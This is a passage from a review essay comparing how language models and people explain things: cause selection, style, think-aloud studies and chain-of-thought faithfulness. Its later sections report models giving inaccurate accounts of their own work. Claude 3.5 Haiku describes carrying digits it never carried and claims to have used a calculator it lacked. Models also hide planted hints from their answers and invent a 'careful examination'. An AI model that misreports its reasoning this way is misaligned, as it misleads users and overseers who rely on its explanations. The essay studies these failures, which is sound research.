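The models look worse when compared on how people's choices were spread over the options. Besch and Gerstenberg measured this with cross-entropy, the same quantity that pretraining reduces. Using half of the human participants to predict the other half gave 0.86 nats. Llama 70B scored 1.65, GPT-5.2 scored 1.75, and the small models did worse still. All four models predicted the human choices less well than a program that gives each option a probability of one third regardless of the story, which would score 1.10 (the natural logarithm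 of 3).

This is possible because a model can often pick the most popular option and still give it far too high a probability. If a model chose the same option all 50 times, the scoring method gave each of the others a probability of about 1%. Each person who chose one of those added about 4.6 nats to the model's penalty. The model that nearly always explained Bert's shorts by the heat received the same penalty.

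Some of this overconfidence may come from the method. Besch and Gerstenberg sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's most likely option come up more often than its own probabilities would imply. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first or ask what the questioner meant. All four had already been trained as assistants, so the results don't show whether pretraining had produced a better match that later training made worse.

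The models' choices of foil were also less closely related to their judgements about what could have happened instead. Those judgements accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choices, but 37% in GPT-5.2's, 31% in Llama 70B's, 16% in Mistral 7B's and 3% in Qwen 7B's. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the larger models partly reproduce the human pattern without reliably basing it on the same expectations. They advise chatbot users to state the foil, for example by asking why Sally opened the window *instead of turning on the air conditioning*.

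### Which cause gets a mention

The best test of inherited selectivity would be whether models name the same causes as people. Psychologists have found a pattern that would make this test demanding. Suppose a vault opens only if two managers both turn their keys. Tom turns his every morning, while Priya is rarely there. One morning both turn their keys and the vault opens. People tend to say it opened because of Priya. If either key would have been enough, they tend to name Tom instead. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites a series of experiments in which people selected the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and the normal one when either was enough.

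A model that had only learned to mention unusual events would get the first case right and the second wrong. A model that always mentioned both keys would be more thorough than people but would match them in neither case. Researchers could also invent new stories with the same structure, so the model could not rely on having read the originals.

*MoCa* (2023), which compares people's and models' judgements about causes and morality, lists several other factors that affect what people choose as a cause. People are more likely to blame a machine that malfunctions than one that works as it should, and they choose actions over failures to act. What a person knew at the time also affects whether others see them as the cause.

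A model that judges causes as people do might still explain events differently. For example, it might agree with most people about whether Priya's key caused the vault to open, but mention both keys, the lock and the opening hours when asked why the vault is open. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) combines models with psychological theory to try to bring their causal judgements closer to people's. That could be useful, but because the system gets help from the theory, it can't show what a model learned from human text. No published study appears to have asked people and models to explain the same events freely and then counted which causes each of them named.

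### Simple, broad and purposeful explanations

Researchers already have good tests of whether people prefer simpler explanations. In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) told participants that aliens get a fever only when two proteins are present. One disease produces both proteins. A second produces one of them, and a third and a fourth each produce the other. Participants also learned how many aliens in a thousand had each disease. They then explained a case of the fever by choosing between the first disease alone and a combination of diseases that would also have guaranteed it.

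Pacer and colleagues compared people's answers with four mathematical rules for picking an explanation. Rules based only on which state of affairs was most probable, given the fever, matched the answers poorly. Two others did better. One selects the explanation that makes the fever most likely relative to the rival explanations. The other adds causes to an explanation one at a time and stops when another cause would add too little influence on the outcome.

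These materials are only text and numbers, so researchers could easily give them to a language model with the diseases renamed. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or an equivalent one for broad explanations or for explanations that appeal to a purpose. Human data already exist for the last kind too. Gyevnar and colleagues collected people's explanations of fourteen driving scenarios, together with ratings, and could give models the same scenarios.

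People do not always prefer the simpler explanation. *Explainable agency* (2024) reports that people who prefer a simple explanation at first can change their minds when given strong, specific evidence for a more complex one. A human-like model would switch at about the same point, so experimenters should vary the strength of the evidence as well as counting how often the model chooses a single cause.

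The closest evidence comes from *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), in which people and models rated the same explanations of why a system had recommended something. Both tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a correlation between length and rating of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. This may not be a preference for length itself, since longer explanations can also contain more information.

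However, the models preferred explanations based only on the user's history, while people preferred a version whose claims about the user's tastes and the system's workings could not have been true. People also disagreed with each other substantially more than the models did. So a model may share the human liking for long explanations without sharing human taste in general, and it may not write the kind of explanation it rates highly.

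### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would ask people, base models and the assistants made from those base models the same questions. Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend using a model with publicly available training data, which would also let researchers check whether a question, or something close to it, had appeared in training. People, not a language model, should write the questions, and some should be hard enough for both people and models to get wrong. The questions should also include pairs such as the two vaults, where people are known to change their explanation.

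Because a base model only continues text, researchers would have to place each question in a suitable passage, such as a forum thread or a letter to a newspaper. The human participants should write for the same forum or newspaper, without help from a chatbot. Otherwise, a difference between people and models could just come from the type of text, such as a forum post or a textbook. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* had pretrained-only models, among others, write explanations, so getting explanations from base models is feasible.

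Each question would need answers from many people and many samples from each model, because the spread of the answers matters as much as the most common answer. The samples should follow the model's own probabilities, without a setting that favours the most likely outputs.

Human raters would then read all the explanations in random order without knowing who or what wrote them. Headings and bullet points would reveal which explanations came from assistants, so the researchers should remove formatting first. Raters should record which causes an explanation names and which obvious ones it omits, whether it gives an example, and whether its steps lead to its conclusion. This would be more informative than recording only whether it lists factors. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) would be a useful starting point, since it contains 26,000 explanations that people and models such as GPT-4o wrote for the same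 four kinds of task. But its scoring guide covers what makes an explanation good, so comparing the causes would require new ratings.

A model should count as matching people if it predicts their explanations about as well as one half of the people predicts the other half. If base models came close to that standard and assistants did not, the models would have learned human habits in pretraining, and post-training would have changed them. If only the assistants came close, the resemblance would be real, but the imitation hypothesis would be wrong about its origin. If base models named different causes from people writing in the same context, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, even if the models' explanations sounded human.

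## The case that model explanations are more polished than human ones

Nobody seems to have run that full experiment on explanations, but linguists have come close with other kinds of text. They gave base models and assistants the opening of a human-written text and compared each continuation with the writer's own. Much of what they found supports the view that model explanations are more polished than human ones.

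People who hold this view think model explanations are consistently longer, smoother, less personal and less hesitant than ordinary human ones. If someone asked Bert why he was wearing shorts, he might say, "Dunno, it's hot, and these were clean." An assistant explaining the same choice would probably write two tidy sentences about heat and comfort.

### Where the polish could come from

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) attributes this polish to the training text, much of which is expert explanation. A textbook proof leaves out the author's false starts, so a model that predicts such text well will leave them out too. In this version of the imitation hypothesis, models imitate people who had time to revise.

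The other proposed causes arise in post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) notes that developers choose example answers that are helpful, polished and structured, so these answers vary much less than text on the web. The model learns to predict them just as it earlier learned to predict web pages, which makes it likely to produce tidy answers.

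In training on preference ratings, raters choose between answers, a separate program learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the answers it scores highly more probable. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the full causal chain about Bert's shorts and 40% prefer a brief remark about the heat. If people wrote the two explanations in those proportions, pretraining would teach a model to produce both. Training on ratings rewards giving the full chain every time, because raters are more likely to prefer it. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

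*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) uses ratings to explain the headings, lists and bold type in assistants' answers. The people who rate answers tend to be educated and technical, and to prefer well-organised prose. They may well prefer long and confident answers too. This explanation is plausible, but finished text can't confirm it, because training on tidy example answers would have the same effect.

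Developers may also have trained their models to avoid giving opinions, which is how Kunz and Kuhlmann explain the shortage of subjective explanations. If so, an assistant would be less likely than a person to recommend Lisbon for its beautiful architecture and great food.

Finally, models learn partly from text that models wrote. *SCAR* (2024) compared example answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo with human ones. The model's answers often had the same structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while the human answers varied more. When asked about sorting algorithms, the model reliably offered standard methods such as merge sort, but people sometimes suggested unusual ones such as the notoriously slow Stooge sort. A model trained on GPT-3.5's answers would learn from less varied text.

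If model explanations are polished mainly because of expert-written training text, base models' explanations should be about as polished as those of assistants. The polish should appear only after post-training if post-training is responsible for it.

### Base models, assistants and human writers

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts and television scripts to news and academic articles. They gave six models the first passage, asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and assistant versions of two sizes of Llama 3. All six produced usable continuations for 8,290 of the texts.

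Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 features of grammar and style. GPT-4o used clauses such as "leaning on his agility" 5.3 times as often as the human writers did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The assistant versions of Llama also used both more often, but the base versions stayed close to the human rates.

Word choice followed the same pattern. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations and was 155 times as common there as in the human texts. The words the base models overused look more like accidents. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single document.

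The base and assistant versions of Llama had the same pretraining, so expert-written text in the pretraining data can't explain the difference between them. But the base models did not write exactly like people. A classifier that used all the features misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human. A simpler classifier that added up the features without considering how they combine was about 75% accurate for the base models and far more accurate for the assistants. So the base models seem to use each feature about as often as people do, but in different combinations.

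Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test in British English and Czech. They scored each text on several scales, such as one from involved and conversational to informational. Human writing also shifts along these scales within a text, so they used the difference between two parts of the same human text as a baseline. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters differed from the English originals by about that much. Most other models made the texts more informational and spelled out what a human writer had left to the context. In Czech, every model did worse and no base model worked properly, so the close match in English probably depends on plenty of training text.

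Some of the gap between base models and assistants may come from their prompts. Unlike a base model, an assistant tends to summarise a text or answer the questions in it unless told to continue it. Milička and colleagues found that with ChatGPT's long standard instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like the newer GPT-4 models than like itself with a short instruction. So an assistant's polish depends partly on its prompt, and a different prompt may reduce it.

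*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* controlled for more of these differences by giving pairs of base models and assistants the same human-written openings and comparing continuations of the same length. The assistants' continuations shared fewer exact word sequences with ordinary human text than the base models' did.

Reinhart and colleagues could not tell which part of post-training was responsible, because developers don't publish enough about it. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human preferences reduced the variety of a model's outputs compared with training on example answers alone. We would expect this if ratings reward the same answer every time. *Narrative Flattening* follows one family of models through each stage of training and examines the fiction they write, an approach that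 would also work for explanations.

The results in English also suggest that model-written web text had done little harm. According to Milička and colleagues, OpenAI's base model davinci-002 was the last model trained on text without any output from earlier models. It did very well, particularly at leaving things to the context, where most models failed. But the base version of Llama 3.1 did better overall, even though its training text may have contained much model output. Model-written example answers could still be an important cause, because they are introduced in post-training, after the base model is trained.

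All these studies compared continuations of stories, news reports and conversations. Explanations use the same grammar, so the change in style probably affects them too. But the studies can't show whether post-training changes which causes a model mentions.

### Less personal, but not always less hesitant

There is strong evidence that models write less personally than people do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model's help had about half as many pronouns as essays they wrote themselves, and used impersonal arguments in place of first-person experience. When three models revised human drafts, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked to make minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns.

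Suppression of opinion can't fully explain this. Training against bias might stop an assistant from offering its own opinions, but here the models were editing essays that expressed someone else's. They seem to have imposed a formal, noun-heavy style regardless of whose opinions they were.

It is less clear whether people are more hesitant than models in writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models used more negations and adverbial clauses than human scientists, which suggests they qualify their statements more. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, GPT-4o used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while every version of Llama used them less often.

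A statement can be qualified without being hesitant. "Yeast makes bread rise, although temperature also matters" limits a claim, whereas "I think it's the yeast, but I'd have to look it up" shows that the speaker is unsure. People often remove hesitant remarks before they publish, so we need to look at what they say while they are still working something out.

### Thinking aloud as a yardstick

People who think aloud speak during the task, so they have less chance to reconstruct a neat story afterwards. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

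Speaking might change how people think, so another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for those who thought aloud, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Thinking aloud also made people about seven seconds slower on average. But both groups found the same problems hard, and an earlier analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes people's behaviour.

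A bigger limitation is what people leave unsaid. Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the participants had said nothing relevant, although the program checked every 20 seconds whether they were speaking enough. People also tend not to mention steps so practised that they hardly notice them. A model's trace can't contain such silences, whether or not its text reflects the work behind the answer. Some of the difference between think-aloud protocols and traces therefore comes from comparing speech with writing.

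### A model playing a novice

Borchers and colleagues used 630 think-aloud remarks by ten students, nine of them undergraduates, solving chemistry problems with a tutoring program. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next remark. In one condition, they gave it only the student's previous remark. In the other, they added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

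The researchers measured how similar two remarks were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means little in common and 1 is the maximum. GPT-4.1's remarks had an average similarity of 0.16 to what the students actually said next, or 0.19 with the extra context. They were also closer than the students' remarks to what had come before, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more. After a student had said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1's remark introduced a step-by-step explanation and then gave the whole solution. It did much the same after "Let's get the second hint".

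The low similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how well one student could predict another's next remark. Students probably couldn't do this very well, especially when the remark is two words long. The greater closeness to the context is more informative, but the length of the model's remarks may have exaggerated it. A long remark that restates the problem will resemble a context that includes the problem. This may be why the gap doubled when the researchers added more context.

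GPT-4.1 was also playing a role, so its remarks show how it writes when asked to sound like a beginner, not how it solves chemistry problems. The researchers deliberately told it little about how beginners talk, and a more detailed prompt might have produced a better imitation. Still, they asked for a single remark from a novice and often got a complete solution, which suggests that the model strongly tends to write finished explanations.

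GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model put their average chance of success at 69% with little context and 83% with more. When asked for yes-or-no answers instead, it predicted success on 42% of the steps with little context and 56% with more. The question format therefore accounted for much of the overestimate. With either format, the model was barely better than chance at predicting which steps the students would get right.

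Borchers and colleagues suggest several reasons for the polish besides expert-written text. People have limited working memory, so they break off or lose track when a problem gets difficult. They also get frustrated, doubt themselves, and learn as they go. A model can write about frustration, but it does not have to struggle through the problem as a student does. These differences would matter even if the training text were full of novices thinking aloud. Both models in the study were assistants, so we can't separate these causes from the effects of post-training. It would help to give a base model a real transcript and see whether its continuation is as fragmented as the student's.

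### When the reasoning fails

Reasoning traces allow a more direct comparison, because the model solves the problem itself instead of playing a student. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, analysed about 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 think-aloud recordings from people. The direct comparison between the two covers only 30 problems, with all the human recordings but just 450 model traces, one from each of 15 models per problem. Ten of the problems were story problems with definite answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended cases.

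Li and colleagues compiled 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science. These include breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, working backwards from the goal, and self-awareness, which means assessing one's own knowledge or ability. GPT-4.1 marked the passages in each trace that showed an element, and scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers gave it definitions, scoring rules and examples, refined on a pilot set of human traces. They also adjusted the scores for length, because longer traces tend to contain more of the elements.

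Every element that people used also appeared in the model traces, and 25 of the 28 appeared more often there. Models scored 67% higher than people on putting steps in order. People scored 7.5% higher on self-awareness and 21.6% higher on awareness of their circumstances.

One problem was what to do about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant and a small model, Olmo 3 7B, both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant wrote 285 words and said the slow replies hurt because "timely texting is important to me". The model wrote 744 words and analysed the situation as something a user had described.

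The groups differed most when they got the answer wrong. The table gives average scores for four elements, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
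| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

People's reasoning was usually much less coherent when they failed, but models' reasoning was almost as coherent when they failed as when they succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that a reader can miss a failure because the trace is coherent.

People also talked more about their own limits when they failed, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems". The score for self-awareness rose only from 0.82 to 0.88, but most other elements became rarer, so it made up a larger share of what people said. Elements that monitor or control reasoning, including self-awareness, made up 25% of the reasoning in failed human traces and 17% in successful ones. Models scored 0.87 for self-awareness in successful traces and 0.80 overall, so their score must have been lower in failed ones.

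Readers can still spot a failed model trace, because it contains far less checking than a successful one. Looking for checks might therefore be more useful than judging how smoothly the trace reads. But a lack of checks may just mean that the problem was hard to check. Models checked their steps and progress much less on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, while people did so about equally on both. Li and colleagues think this may result from post-training on tasks with checkable answers. If so, that training teaches models to check their work mainly when a definite answer is available.

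There are also reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The averages imply that people got roughly 38% of the answers right, while models got nearly 80%. Many of the failed human traces may therefore come from people who found the problems too hard or gave up early. And only about 90 model traces failed. People don't always do less when they fail, since in Wurgaft and colleagues' number game they tried more calculations on the problems they got wrong.

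GPT-4.1 may also have rated a model's written prose as more coherent than an automatic transcript of someone talking. But that would lower the scores of both successful and failed human traces, so it can't easily explain the large difference between them.

The 15 models were not independent of each other either. At least nine had learned to reason from traces written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, or were built on a model that had. This training is a clear case of one model's style passing to others, and it may be one reason why different models used the elements in very similar proportions, as Li and colleagues found.

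### Which human text?

Supporters of the imitation hypothesis can reply that published human prose is polished too. An assistant that explains body temperature like a physiology textbook may be imitating people very well, and would seem inhuman only when compared with a transcript of someone talking.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that simply continued text, though that version had also received some post-training. The two versions differed in style mainly in fiction, and much less in press and academic writing. Borchers and colleagues note that experts are more coherent than novices when they think aloud, so GPT-4.1 might have seemed less unusual if it had been compared with chemistry professors.

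But even professional writing doesn't account for all of the difference. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared models with English news text. Assistants from 2025 wrote longer sentences than journalists or older models, but used a less varied vocabulary and fewer kinds of grammatical construction. The newer models wrote less like the journalists than the older ones did. This is compatible with Milička and colleagues' result, because each article can have a normal style for a news report even if the articles are too similar to each other. Zuo and colleagues likewise found that models' explanations were more alike than people's.

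The amount of polish also depends on the model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared reviews by people with reviews by six models. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among the models whose reviews differed more from the human ones and showed less variety. Each model also had its own recognisable style, though many models may depart from human writing in similar ways.

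The right comparison depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks why bread rises may be happy with an answer that reads like a good cookbook. Someone who asks about a friend's texting might otherwise have asked another friend and got a shorter, more personal reply. Reinhart and colleagues found that assistants kept their dense style even when they were supposed to continue informal speech, so the comparison with published prose doesn't justify that style there. The comparison isn't very useful for reasoning traces either, because textbook authors correct their mistakes before publishing a solution, while people often read a trace to find out whether the model has made one.

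## The case that models copy the form of an explanation and not its source

Checking a trace for mistakes makes sense only if the trace is related to how the model reached its answer. Sceptics doubt that it always is. They are more doubtful about self-explanations, which a model usually writes after answering.

### A second prediction

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a simple version of the argument. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model writes the explanation the same way it wrote the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another. A true account of the answer would have to draw on the training data, the model's internal numbers or its activity while it wrote the answer. Sarkar argues that if the model can't use this information while writing the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it.

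In the car example, the chatbot could base its explanation only on the conversation, which the user can read too. Any sensible reader of the conversation might suggest "Because you mentioned that the headlights were dim". Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. He thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous a word, since it implies that the model looked back at what it had done.

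He also describes New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said that it was and that legal databases contained it. That answer came from the same kind of prediction as the invented cases, so it was no use as a check.

Sarkar's argument is weakest in its condition that a language model passes only words forward. The model's attention layers also carry the results of internal calculations from earlier places in the text to later ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and influenced the word that ended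 that line.

So something the model had worked out but not written down affected its text several words later. A self-explanation could in principle draw on earlier activity in the same way. Sarkar's argument shows that predicting text doesn't require such a link, but not that a link is impossible. Supporters of introspection think training can create one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

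Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to check how it explained a simple sum.

The units inside a language model are hard to interpret because most serve several unrelated purposes. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activity using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They used this model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how strongly each raised or lowered the others and the final output.

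The graph for 36 + 59 has two routes that run in parallel:

- The approximate route starts with features for adding something near 57. These lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92.
- The exact route starts with a feature for a number ending in 9. It leads to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5.

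Neither route is enough alone, but 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the same sum, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

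The model's reply is a good justification, because anyone who follows its steps will get 95, but it appears to be false as an explanation of how the model got the answer. The graph has no carrying step, and it includes an estimate that the reply leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by simulating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums in a different way, as training adjusted its internal numbers. Schoolbooks explain how to carry the 1, but hardly anyone writes about adding by the two routes in the graph, so the model had few accurate explanations to imitate.

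More charitably, the model may have been responding to a request for a method that works, since that is often what people want when they ask "How did you get that?" about a sum. But a user who wanted to know what the model had done would still get the wrong idea.

### What an attribution graph can show

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. They weaken or swap features there and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

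One such test involved the feature for adding 6 and 9, which was also active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the correct year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model add.

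But the method misses a lot. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successful ones. The replacement model doesn't capture some of the original model's activity, which they can only mark as error. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. In a task about opposites, an important interaction ran through attention, so the graph did not show it.

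Graphs and interventions are therefore better at showing that a route exists than at showing that no other route does. The claim that Haiku did not carry the 1 is a claim that a route doesn't exist. A carrying mechanism could be hidden in the part of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained, though it would hardly be needed, since the two visible routes already give the right answer. The graph also traces the source of "95", not of the words "carried the 1". It supports the claim that the explanation doesn't match the calculation, but the idea that the model was simulating human explanations remains a hypothesis.

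The same method sometimes finds that a model's written working is accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku's written working matched the graph, which showed the model computing the square root of 64. On another problem, which required the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, and it gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it got 0.8 by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model wrote steps that led to the new one. A suggested answer had no such effect on the square root, which the model always worked out correctly. Haiku's written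 steps therefore matched its calculations only some of the time, and a reader who saw only the steps could easily have missed the difference.

### Planting a hint

Most researchers test a model's explanations from the outside. They ask the model a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

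Turpin and others used this approach in their 2023 experiments with biased prompts. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to two models trained to write long reasoning traces. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

These figures come from a summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The paper extended the test to twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases.

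Young then searched the traces and the final answers separately for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor". The table gives the results for six of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
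| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young probably goes too far in concluding that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A trace can contain the word "professor" just because it repeats the question. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint, the rate was 69.7% overall and 53.9% for the professor hint, where a method that started with a search for key phrases gave 97.3%. Young's prompts also told the models to select one answer, so a model that gives a short reply without mentioning the hint may just be following instructions.

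Still, the gap between traces and answers is a problem for Sarkar's explanation. GPT-OSS-120B had all the access it needed, since the hint was in its prompt and it had usually just written about the hint in its trace, but its answers never mentioned it. A better explanation is that answers to exam questions normally give reasons from biology or law and don't mention a professor's opinion. This fits the view that models copy the form of an explanation, but it doesn't depend on whether they can observe themselves.

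### Contradictions without hints

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar failures without them. They asked 15 assistants and one base model 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. In each pair, one correct answer is yes and the other is no.

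When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, with the explanation that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One explanation was that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each explanation might seem acceptable alone, but no consistent rule would produce both.

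Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points less accurate on one than on the other and its mistakes matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were much lower for models that write long traces, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

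A contradiction doesn't prove that the model settled on its answer first. The wording of a question might cause it to recall a different release date for a film and answer from that date. The trace would then describe the reasoning accurately even though it was wrong about the film. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found that only the facts changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model. In about 18%, the model kept the same facts and changed its argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. They could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in a model's internal activity before it began to reason.

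They found another kind of failure when models solved university competition mathematics problems. One problem was to find the positive whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then referred to a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that n = 1 was the only possibility. The answer is correct, but the model's written reasoning contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

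Mathematicians often write that a careful examination rules out the remaining cases, and they have usually done that examination. The model wrote the same kind of sentence without showing the examination. It could have done some of the work internally, but that is hard to believe because it went from one failed attempt to a claim about every larger n.

### Is leaving something out the same as getting it wrong?

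Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on a vast number of calculations, so any readable account must leave most of them out. An explanation that gives some of the real reasons but omits the hint would be selective, as human explanations are, but not false.

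They tested this on three small assistants from the Llama and Gemma families. A single trace left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. They then sampled each answer 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For one question, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of samples in which the model followed the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, the chance for the Gemma model came close to 0.9 at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose for any of them when the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the answers.

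Zaman and Srivastava infer that many explanations omitted the professor because they were incomplete, but the results are also consistent with a less favourable reading. If each trace independently mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is already 0.89 when p is 0.13. A user normally sees one explanation, and at that value of p it would not mention the professor 87% of the time.

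They reply that random mentions would not produce a steady rise, and that chance should affect all three kinds of hint similarly. Neither point is convincing. The formula can never fall as k increases, whatever the model does. And if the probability of a mention were 0.001 for the black squares, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be only about 0.016, so the curve would look flat. The results show that models mention some cues far more readily than others, but not why a cue is missing from a particular trace. The levels are also uncertain, because the model that judged the traces found only 31% of the mentions that human annotators had found.

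Their other evidence is stronger. They took a trace that was influenced by the professor hint but didn't mention the professor, and gave it back to the model that wrote it, with the original question but no hint. The trace alone made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models and all three sets of questions. So the text helped produce the answer and wasn't just added afterwards. This limits how far the sceptical view can extend to reasoning traces.

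A trace can help produce an answer and still mislead the reader about where the answer came from. In Tan's admissions example, a colleague might admit a student because of an officer's notes on grades and essays. The notes would affect the decision but hide the preference that shaped them.

People explain a forest fire by mentioning the lightning and leaving out the oxygen, because the lightning made the difference. In these experiments, the hint made the difference, since the model gives one answer without it and another with it. By human standards, an explanation should mention the hint first, so people's selectivity doesn't fully excuse a model for omitting it.

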